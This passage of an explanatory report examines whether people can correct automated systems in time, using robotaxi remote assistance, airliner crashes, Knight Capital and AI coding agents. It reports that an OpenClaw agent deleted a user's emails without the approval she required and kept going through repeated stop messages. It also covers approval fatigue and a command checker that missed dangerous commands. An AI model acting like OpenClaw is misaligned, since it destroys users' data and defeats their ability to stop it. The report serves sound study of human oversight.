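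*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work showing that an unpredictable delay is worse than a steady one of similar length. This makes sense because a driver can learn to turn the wheel a fixed fraction of a second early, but can't learn a correction that keeps changing. Even with no delay, Russell's test-track drivers needed practice to adjust to a single change in the steering.

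Remote drivers also know less about the car's surroundings. Kamtam and colleagues list difficulty judging depth and viewpoint, and the lack of physical cues such as force and sound. Someone in the car can feel the tyres slipping or hear a siren behind them. More cameras and displays can supply some of this information, but they give the remote driver more to look at.

In the motorway example, the five steps and the machine's response took 6.2 of the seven seconds available. A total signal delay of 0.4 seconds would cut the spare time from 0.8 seconds to 0.4, even if the remote driver was already watching that car. If they also needed half a second to connect, the car would hit the barrier. Remote driving is therefore a poor substitute for the driver in a motorway emergency. It is more practical for moving a car that has already stopped, because at 10 mph the car travels less than 2 metres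 during a 0.4-second delay.

### Answering the car's questions

Most robotaxi companies use remote assistance instead. In February 2026, the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff and published the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Nearly all the companies stressed that their staff did not drive, but Tesla replied that its staff could take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, Waymo told Markey that some of its American staff could prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but had done so only in training.

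The companies' average one-way delays ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. Markey's office considers this variation a serious risk, though it acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. For a stopped car waiting for an answer, a quarter of a second probably matters little, because the remote assistant takes much longer to read the question and look at the scene. It matters more whether someone is free to answer and whether the answer is right.

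On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped near a school bus and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB found that an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

All seven companies had assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car followed it. A car that requests help because its software is uncertain cannot easily recognise a wrong answer unless it has other evidence to check the answer against.

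Markey's office also asked whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. About half of Waymo's remote assistance workers are overseas and need only a local licence. This agent was in Michigan, so moving the overseas jobs to the United States would not have prevented the mistake.

### How many people does a fleet need?

None of the seven companies would tell Markey's office how often its cars need human help. Without this figure, outsiders cannot work out how many staff a company needs. The basic calculation is simple:

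*average number of people busy = requests per hour × hours per request*

Suppose 3,000 cars each need 30 seconds of help once an hour. Their requests would occupy 25 people on average. The company would need more than 25, because requests sometimes bunch together by chance, but about 40 would nearly always be enough if the requests arrive independently. If each car instead needed help every five minutes, the same fleet would occupy 300 people on average.

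Waymo disclosed in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time, or about one for every 43 cars. Some of the 70 belong to a team with other duties, such as coordinating with emergency services. The agents respond only when a car sends a request for help and do not watch the cars continuously.

If all 70 answered requests, they could easily handle the quiet hour in the example, but they would be overwhelmed if each car made a request every five minutes. They could answer 140 requests a minute, so helping each of the 3,000 cars once would take over 21 minutes. Every car would wait about 16 minutes for each four and a half minutes of driving, and some 2,300 cars would be in the queue at any moment.

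Estimates of how many remote operators are needed depend heavily on how often cars are assumed to need help. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites a calculation by Goodall that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States. Goodall assumed that a car needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours. At that rate, one operator who was always busy could serve about 4,800 cars, over a hundred times as many as Waymo has per agent. Spare capacity and other duties must explain part of the gap. But the assumed rate may also be too low, because Goodall based it on how often Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018, and a driverless car may request a quick confirmation in many situations where a test driver would have let it continue.

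An average is also a poor guide to staffing if many cars need help at once. If 1,500 cars asked at the same moment, 70 people answering each in 30 seconds would take almost 11 minutes to reach the last one. In *Beyond Safety Drivers* (2019), Daw and Hampshire analyse how to staff a remote support centre, weighing the number of agents against the reliability of the support and the safety of the vehicles. Larger batches of requests require more staff, which leaves more people idle on an ordinary day.

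### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledged that a spike in these requests had created a backlog, and that slow responses had added to the congestion.

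*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the city's transport authority (SFCTA), describes the consequences. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. At a hearing the following March, Waymo said the surge in requests had delayed its responses to both the cars and the emergency services' hotline. It declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although it had published worldwide figures two weeks earlier.

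More staff would have shortened the queue, but other problems would have remained. Axios reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025), and a car with no connection cannot reach an agent, even if one is free. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if they handle each car as a separate request.

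Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. It was sensible for each car to request confirmation, but the trouble came from so many requests at once. This was predictable because the cars had the same software and relied on the same small pool of helpers. Ordinary drivers also cope badly with a power cut, but each car has its own driver and doesn't have to wait for a shared helper.

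Waymo's main remedy is to give the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". If the cars ask remote staff for confirmation less often, queues should be shorter, but humans will check fewer decisions. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often those checks prevented mistakes, which Waymo has not disclosed. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argues that the episode shows remote assistance needs to be regulated. California has since adopted standards for remote staff, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

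### The argument for skipping Level 3

If a car can reach a safe state without anyone's help, remote staff only have to get it moving again. Sterling Anderson, chief product officer of General Motors (GM), is among the engineers who think carmakers should aim for this directly, without first selling cars that rely on a fallback user. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, quotes him as saying, "We are not developing L3 autonomy." He thinks the SAE levels look like a continuous scale but hide a gap between systems that need a human ready to take over and those that do not.

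A Level 3 car lets its driver look away, so sometimes the driver will respond late or not at all. If the car can handle those cases safely, it doesn't need the driver as a fallback. Otherwise, its safety depends on a driver whom the carmaker allows to watch a film.

The weak point is the word "safely". A car that stops in a live motorway lane has handled the situation after a fashion, but a driver who takes over could have prevented the stop. Suppose a car has to give up driving ten times in a million kilometres, and its driver responds in time on nine of those occasions. The driver has reduced ten dangerous stops to one. An unreliable fallback can therefore still be worth having, provided that

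*crash risk in a takeover < crash risk in an automatic stop*

If the road has a wide hard shoulder, letting the car stop itself may well be safer than handing it over at 120 km/h to someone who has just looked up from a phone. The takeover may be safer where there is no hard shoulder. Measuring both risks on the same roads could settle part of the disagreement about Level 3, but the simulator experiments on takeovers do not measure either.

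There are other reasons for keeping a human in the car. That person doesn't need a phone signal, and if a thousand cars get into trouble at once, each has someone to deal with it. They may also notice an error that the car has missed, as practised drivers usually did in the silent-failure experiment by Wang, He and colleagues. A car that must cope alone also needs expensive backups, such as the duplicate steering, braking and 12-volt power in GM's test vehicles.

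These benefits shrink as the system improves and its driver watches it less closely. A driver who is asleep cannot serve as a fallback. The case for a human fallback is therefore strongest when the system is mediocre and the driver is attentive, but few buyers would pay extra for that combination.

GM's system will start on highways in 2028, and reports when it was first announced said that people would still have to take over for off-ramps and complicated city streets. These handovers are predictable and much less demanding than avoiding an unexpected obstacle. Anderson's stated aim, a car that operates safely "without continuous supervision", would fit Level 3 as well as Level 4. A better test of the level is what the car does if its driver is asleep when it reaches the exit.

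### Why Mercedes and BMW withdrew

While GM was planning to skip Level 3, two of the three carmakers that had sold Level 3 systems gave them up. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* reports that BMW decided to drop its system from the 7 Series when it updated the car in April 2026. Mercedes had already left its Drive Pilot system out of the updated S-Class.

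Neither company gave safety as the reason. BMW cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. Its system cost €6,000 and worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h, so its main use was letting drivers read in traffic jams. Mercedes's Drive Pilot reached 95 km/h in Germany. Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that in the United States it worked only in clear daylight on certain highways in California and Nevada, and that the subscription cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware. Mercedes had also ended its contract with the supplier of the system's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

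Both companies went back to Level 2. BMW's replacement will probably cost about €1,450, as it does in the iX3, and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h as long as they keep watching the road. It is cheaper and more useful, but drivers have a harder job because they must now catch the system's mistakes themselves, at more than twice the speed. The drivers in the BlueCruise crashes failed to catch such mistakes.

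Carmakers are still working on Level 3. A Mercedes spokesman said the company expected to have another system within two or three years, with much more benefit for customers. In October 2026, Volkswagen received permission to test Level 3 cars on real roads in Hefei, China, as Vimal (2026) reports in *Volkswagen cleared for Level 3 autonomous driving trials in China*. The withdrawals show that slow, expensive systems sold poorly, but they are weak evidence about whether drivers can act as a fallback, because so few people used the systems.

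### Do driverless cars crash less?

The best independent comparison so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. This was difficult because companies must report even minor bumps involving driverless cars to the federal government, while people often don't report theirs to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They found that only 22 per cent of the crashes involving Level 4 vehicles were definitely or possibly serious enough to report.

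Motor1's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) quotes Waymo's own published comparison. The driverless cars do better in both comparisons.

| Type of crash | Driverless Waymo rate compared with human drivers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any that people would report to the police | 68% lower | Teoh and colleagues |
| Waymo hits the vehicle in front | 91% lower | Teoh and colleagues |
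| Another vehicle hits the Waymo from behind | 40% lower | Teoh and colleagues |
| Causes an injury | 82% lower | Waymo, quoted by Motor1 |
| Causes serious harm | 95% lower | Waymo, quoted by Motor1 |

The figure for rear-end crashes is informative because a cautious robot that brakes or stops unexpectedly might be expected to be hit more often. The method has two weaknesses. It relies on companies' own descriptions of crashes, and it uses a judgement about what a reasonable person would report instead of a count of what people did report. If real drivers often fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would, the human rate is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than 68 per cent.

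Partial automation has no comparable record. Research published in 2024 by the same institute and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found little evidence in insurance claims and crash records that Level 2 systems prevent crashes. The contrast with Waymo's results does not by itself show that the human fallback is the problem, or that removing it makes cars safe.

The comparisons do not support that conclusion, because each one changes more than the fallback. A proper test would put the same cars on the same roads, with and without a person ready to take over. Teoh and colleagues instead compared a driverless car with people driving ordinary cars by hand. The human group includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and cars with worn brakes. Waymo's cars are professionally maintained and have better sensors than a typical Level 2 car, and the company chooses where they operate.

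Suppose human drivers have 100 police-reportable crashes over some distance. With a 68 per cent reduction, Waymo's driverless cars would have 32. A person behind the wheel might have prevented ten of those 32 crashes and caused two others by intervening badly, for a total of 24, or prevented two and caused ten, for a total of 40. The 68 per cent reduction is compatible with either result.

The driverless miles are also probably the easier ones, because a company removes the human driver where its system already works well. The cars still had some human help, from remote staff who responded to their requests for guidance throughout. The results are good evidence that Waymo's whole operation crashes less than human drivers do, but they don't show whether adding a driver to the car would make it safer or less safe, or by how much.

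### When the police had to stop the car

Crash rates also omit errors that happen to hurt nobody. In April 2026, six driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into freeway roadworks. On 18 May, seven more entered roadworks in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo told the federal regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

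Elliot Slade, a passenger, described his ride that month to a local television station. According to Johns (2026), in *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, he saw signs, lights and cones, then felt the car speed up past them. A highway patrol car chased it, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo". Slade understood the error at once but, as a passenger, could not take the wheel, so he had what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access but lacked what they call causal power.

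These were silent failures, at least when the car did not detect the roadworks. Remote staff who respond only to requests have no reason to check a car that detects no problem and so sends no request. Waymo updated the software of 3,871 cars and gave its remote staff more ability to help cars that had entered roadworks. Waymo began returning to the freeways on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while workers cleared debris. Motor1's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how officers swerved to block the car until it stopped and waited. The officers had no contact with Waymo's remote staff before or after. People could still correct the car in real time, but they did so from outside it and had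 to use their own vehicles to block it.

California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department told KQED that the cars' repeated entries into active roadworks posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo told Newsweek that nobody was injured and no car collided in the Highway 101 incident (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

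The ban is compatible with the low crash rates. A car that drives through roadworks without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash count, but it endangers workers who are separated from traffic only by cones. Cars with the same software also tend to repeat the same mistake, and can do so before engineers have had time to correct it. Seven Waymos misread the cones in the same way on the same day, which seven human drivers would be unlikely to do.

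The department has given no date for lifting the restriction. It first wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo's cars still carry passengers on city streets without a driver, and the company continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

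## Do the same limits appear in aircraft, trading and AI agents?

Drivers who fail to correct an automated car are usually short of time, attention or practice. Airline pilots train for emergencies, share the work between two people and, at cruising altitude, are minutes from the ground. Trading firms and people who use AI agents can often stop their systems without anyone getting hurt. If the difficulties were specific to driving, pilots, traders and users of AI agents should cope much better than drivers do.

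### Air France 447: working controls and four minutes

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls. France's air accident investigator, the BEA, used the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened next. According to its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings then disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected.

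| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The copilot flying says "I have the controls" and raises the nose |
| 11 s | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 20 to 31 s | The other copilot notices the climb and asks him several times to descend |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the copilot flying applies full thrust and raises the nose further |
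| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns |
| About 1 min 55 s | The aircraft is falling through 31,500 feet, and recovery is already doubtful |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

The copilot took control at once, so this was an excellent handover judged by takeover time. But he raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the steep climb used up the aircraft's speed. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and the remedy is to lower the nose. Neither copilot ever identified the stall, although they had 46 seconds before the continuous warning, more than six times as long as the driver in the motorway example, and the engines and control surfaces responded to them throughout.

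This crash is the strongest case so far for a better explanation. The flight computers had detected that the speed readings conflicted, but no cockpit message named that fault. The display listed its consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. It also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the main danger was flying too fast. A message such as "Airspeed unreliable" might have led the copilots to the right procedure. The BEA counts the lack of a clear display among the factors behind the crash.

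Yet even a plain, correct warning is of little use to people who have reason to disbelieve it. A synthetic voice repeated the word "stall" to the copilots for most of a minute, and neither of them mentioned it. The BEA suggests several reasons. A different alarm had been sounding for 34 of the previous 46 seconds, and two brief stall warnings at the start may have seemed false. Crews in earlier incidents with faulty airspeed readings had also tended to dismiss the stall warning.

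The warning also misled them about what worked. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings of the wing's angle to the air, and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right action, but it made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. On at least two occasions, the copilot who was flying apparently reacted by raising the nose, which was the wrong action but stopped the warning.

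The captain had nearly 11,000 flying hours, but he had missed the first minute and a half of the emergency. To work out what was wrong, he would have had to question the copilots, who told him they had lost control and had "tried everything". An expert who joins late may need the remaining time just to catch up.

The copilots' training had not prepared them for this failure. Both had practised a loss of airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but no fault messages appeared in that exercise, whereas the real failure produced a stream of them. The skill loss that Bainbridge described is only part of the problem, because neither copilot had ever trained in flying by hand at high altitude.

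### The 737 MAX: a backup that needed too much force

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which lowered the nose automatically when a sensor measured too steep an angle to the air. It did this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS shortly after take-off. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

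Pilots could reverse each stabiliser movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the reading was still high. To disable MCAS, they had to flip two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's motor. After that, they could move the stabiliser only by hand, using a separate wheel.

According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing followed federal guidance in assuming that pilots would readily recognise the fault and act immediately. The House Transportation Committee (2020) reported that the guidelines assume a response within four seconds. It also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic".

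Those six seconds matter because MCAS kept moving the stabiliser in the meantime. Its first movement on the Lion Air flight lasted ten seconds. If the stabiliser moved at a steady rate, a pilot who responded after four seconds would have had to reverse 40 per cent of that movement, and one who took more than ten seconds would have had to reverse all of it.

The crews also faced a harder task than the one Boeing had tested. In its simulator trials, Boeing moved the stabiliser but left out the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that was not happening, and the two pilots' displays disagreed about speed and altitude. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of so many alerts.

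The correction was possible, though. A different crew had faced the same faulty reading on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. After reversing several movements, they noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself and used the cutout switches to turn off its motor. The captain turned the motor back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off again. They finished the flight using the hand wheel. According to the House committee, pilots were largely unaware that MCAS existed, so this crew probably stopped a system that nobody had explained to them.

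The next crew extended the wing flaps for almost two minutes. This would have kept MCAS off, since it worked only with the flaps retracted, but the crew apparently did not realize this. They retracted the flaps, and the movements resumed. They then reversed the movements more than 20 times in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few.

By the time of the Ethiopian flight, the US aviation regulator had told pilots to use the cutout switches if this happened. The crew did so less than three minutes after take-off, based on the BEA's take-off time of 05:38 and the cockpit timeline in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. That stopped MCAS, but the stabiliser was still holding the nose down. About half a minute later, both pilots were straining at the hand wheel and saying that it did not work.

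The wheel is harder to turn at high speed because the force of the air on the stabiliser grows roughly with the square of the speed. An aircraft flying one and a half times as fast meets 2.25 times the force. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* reports that investigators found the wheel was "not movable" above 220 knots if the stabiliser was at least 2.5 degrees out of position. The crew turned the electric motor back on to help move the stabiliser. MCAS then lowered the nose again, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

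Investigators disagree about whether the pilots could have prevented this. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), the Ethiopian authorities called the dive "unrecoverable" and blamed only Boeing. French investigators replied that the captain had left the thrust too high and used the electric switches too little beforehand, which together made the forces unmanageable (AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*). Even on the French account, the hand wheel was useless by the time the crew tried it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the pilots lost causal power during the emergency, although they had identified and used the right switches.

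### Knight Capital: searching while the orders went out

On 1 August 2012, software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders to the stock market while filling 212 small orders from customers. According to *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, from the SEC, the American financial regulator, this resulted in more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. At that rate, the software would have made about 4,000 trades in the 2.72 seconds that an average driver takes to respond to a takeover request.

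Knight had installed new code incorrectly, which activated an old, defective function that could not detect when it had filled an order. According to the SEC, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short another $3.15 billion by the time the orders stopped. These unwanted positions had grown by almost $150 million a minute on average, and they eventually cost the firm more than $460 million.

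According to Quimbee's legal case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the orders continued while technical staff worked to identify and fix the fault. Finding the cause first makes sense when a broken machine does no further damage, but here the losses grew during the diagnosis. The staff needed to know the cause to repair the software, but they could have limited the damage without knowing it, by stopping the orders first.

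That would have made customers with genuine orders wait. A firm can weigh such a delay more easily in advance than its staff can during a crisis, and then program the software to stop at a set limit. Knight had a tool that monitored its risk, but had not connected it to the system that sent the orders, so the tool could not stop them automatically.

Investment Executive reports that Knight's systems also sent automated emails about the faulty code before the market opened, and that the firm did not act on them. Knight therefore had more than the 45 minutes to respond. Someone could have read the emails and investigated the fault before trading started, without losing anything.

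### Approving each action of an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing files. Its user can control it by approving each action before it happens, or by letting it run and interrupting it when something looks wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, the user is in the loop in the first case and on the loop in the second.

Requiring approval removes the time limit, because the agent can wait an hour for an answer, unlike a car at 120 km/h. But a programmer may get dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day, usually while thinking about something else. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and reading a command properly takes ten seconds, the programmer would have to read for nearly three hours for each dangerous command, and most people will start to skim long before that.

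Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 per cent of these requests, and uses the term "approval fatigue" for the way people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97 per cent.

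A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because if 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary request on screen. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

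The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose, so real users may do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which should have made them more careful. The drop during the session is harder to attribute to the test conditions, and it resembles the way airport screeners miss more targets when targets are rare.

Anthropic also gave the same 1,053 commands to an automated checker, which blocked 937 of them. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands that the checker let through. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, but would have interrupted the user for every command. A person who saw only a few doubtful cases might contribute more, but the experiment did not test that.

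In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated checker the default for new sessions on most of its plans. The company was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The developer Simon Willison, who often writes about the security of such tools, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) also pointed out that the checker had missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

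Many users had already stopped approving each action. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

People reject 39 per cent of the plans an agent shows them for a whole task, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. They probably reject some safe plans simply because they dislike them. Still, the rejections show that people do read a request when it comes rarely and concerns something they care about.

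### Interrupting an agent while it works

More experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions and interrupt more often than newer users, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026).

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs with every action approved automatically | About 20% | More than 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

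A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets the figures as a change of strategy, from checking every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but part of the increase may occur because people who have switched off approval requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it.

The figures also do not show whether people interrupt at the right moments. Anthropic used its model Claude to sort the reasons for interruptions, and the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). In 17 per cent of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had enough help to carry on alone. Measuring how reliably users stop harmful actions would also require knowing how many they failed to interrupt. These data predate the change of default in August,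 and Anthropic's newer figures cover approvals but not interruptions.

The agent can also stop to ask a question, which is the closest it comes to a takeover request. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. But like a car, an agent asks only about the difficulties it detects.

### The inbox that kept emptying

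In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of AI alignment at Meta, tried to interrupt an AI agent from her phone and could not. The agent, OpenClaw, was running on a Mac mini and was connected to her email. She had told it to suggest what to delete, but to do nothing until she approved.

Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6.00 p.m., she asked the agent to describe what it was doing. At 6.01 she told it not to do that, at 6.02 to stop, and at 6.03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands to delete old emails. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote. The deletions ended only when she shut down all the agent's processes on the computer, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

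It is unclear how many emails she lost. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, puts the number in the hundreds. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails.

Yue noticed the deletions and understood them well enough to object within about a minute, so neither her attention nor her expertise was the problem. The correction failed at the machine's response. The agent processed her messages only as more text, and no switch on her phone could cut it off. She had to run to another device to stop it.

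Her approval rule had failed in a similar way. Yue said the method had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the agent condenses a long conversation to make room for more. Her instruction to wait was lost in the process. A rule given only in the conversation can be lost without notice, but a permission setting outside the agent would still have blocked the deletions.

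### Speed, undo and pause

A driver's correction either fits into the time budget or does not. With a trading system or an AI agent, the damage usually accumulates until somebody stops it, and some of it may be reversible:

*lasting damage = harmful actions per second × seconds until it stops × share that cannot be undone*

The first factor can be far larger than in driving. An agent can run several commands in the time it takes a person to read one, so someone watching the screen sees mostly what has already happened. If an agent takes two wrong actions a second and its user needs three minutes to stop it (Yue needed at least that long), it will take 360 wrong actions. The user can undo all of them if they are edits to files with a saved history, but none if they are messages to customers.

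Undo therefore gives people time to use an explanation. A user can restore a deleted file until the last copy disappears, which may be weeks away, and has time before then to read an explanation and work out what went wrong. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions it sampled from agents built on its models were irreversible, but the figure is rough because Claude classified the actions, often without seeing the wider system. If software could reliably identify irreversible actions, it could ask for approval about once in every 125 actions instead of every time, and people might still read the requests.

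At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions in an afternoon would take eight irreversible ones. Knight Capital could not simply undo its trades either, and it still held billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions after the orders stopped.

An agent can also usually pause safely. A car that stops in a motorway lane is in danger, and an airliner cannot stop in mid-air, but a paused agent mostly just leaves its work unfinished. Since a needless pause does so little harm, a user should be willing to stop an agent on much weaker evidence than would justify an emergency stop on a motorway. Pausing is riskier in some cases, such as when an agent is halfway through moving a company's database, because it could leave some records in the old system and some in the new one.

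Pausing an agent depends on someone being there to do it. In Anthropic's data from early 2026, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, has agents do research overnight and hand over finished code for review in the morning. Nobody is awake to stop them, so Nuro has to rely on the limits it set the evening before and on being able to reject the work the next day.

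## Who answers for a failure that the human could not correct in time?

If the driver in the motorway example takes the wheel too late and hits the barrier, three kinds of law apply. Vehicle approval rules determine what the manufacturer had to build before it could sell the car. Traffic law sets the driver's duties and the penalties for neglecting them. Civil liability determines who compensates anyone hurt. The approval rules specify timing most precisely, while courts mostly decide afterwards who should have done better.

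### Ten seconds under Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, the main kind of Level 3 system. It applies to manufacturers and leaves the driver's conduct to national traffic law. While the system is on, it must do all the driving and "manage all situations including failures". The system must also recognise when it needs to hand control back to the driver, and then follow a fixed sequence.

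| Time from the takeover request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Give a visual signal with a sound or vibration; stop films and games on its own screens; keep driving |
| By 4 s | Strengthen the warning and include vibration |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begin a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not responded, with hazard lights on |
| Until it stops | Aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², and let the driver take over at any point |

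The car may skip the ten-second wait only after a severe failure, so the ten seconds that Liang and colleagues mention for Mercedes is the legal minimum. At 120 km/h, a car covers 333 metres in that time and another 139 metres while braking at 4 m/s². The total, 472 metres, is about twice the distance to the barrier in the motorway example.

For an event known in advance, such as its motorway exit, the car must make the request early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. The regulation classes roadworks as an unplanned event, so the car only has to make the request once it detects them. But it must keep driving safely in the meantime and be able to stop for a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates. If braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent a collision, it has to make an emergency manoeuvre. At 120 km/h, it reaches that point 111 metres before the barrier.

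On paper, then, the driver in the motorway example could ignore the request for all seven seconds and the car would still stop. But this protection depends on the car detecting the barrier. In a silent failure, the car neither makes the request nor brakes, and the ten seconds never start.

Some of the rules address problems found in experiments. In Sun's simulator, braking switched off the automated steering even if the driver was holding a phone, but under Regulation 157 braking switches off the system only if the driver is also holding the wheel. When a driver takes the wheel in response to a request, the car must also check that they are attentive, for instance by checking that they are looking mainly at the road. That check would not have caught the Volvo drivers who looked straight at the obstacle. The car can also switch off its own screens but not a phone, even though handheld devices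 delay drivers most.

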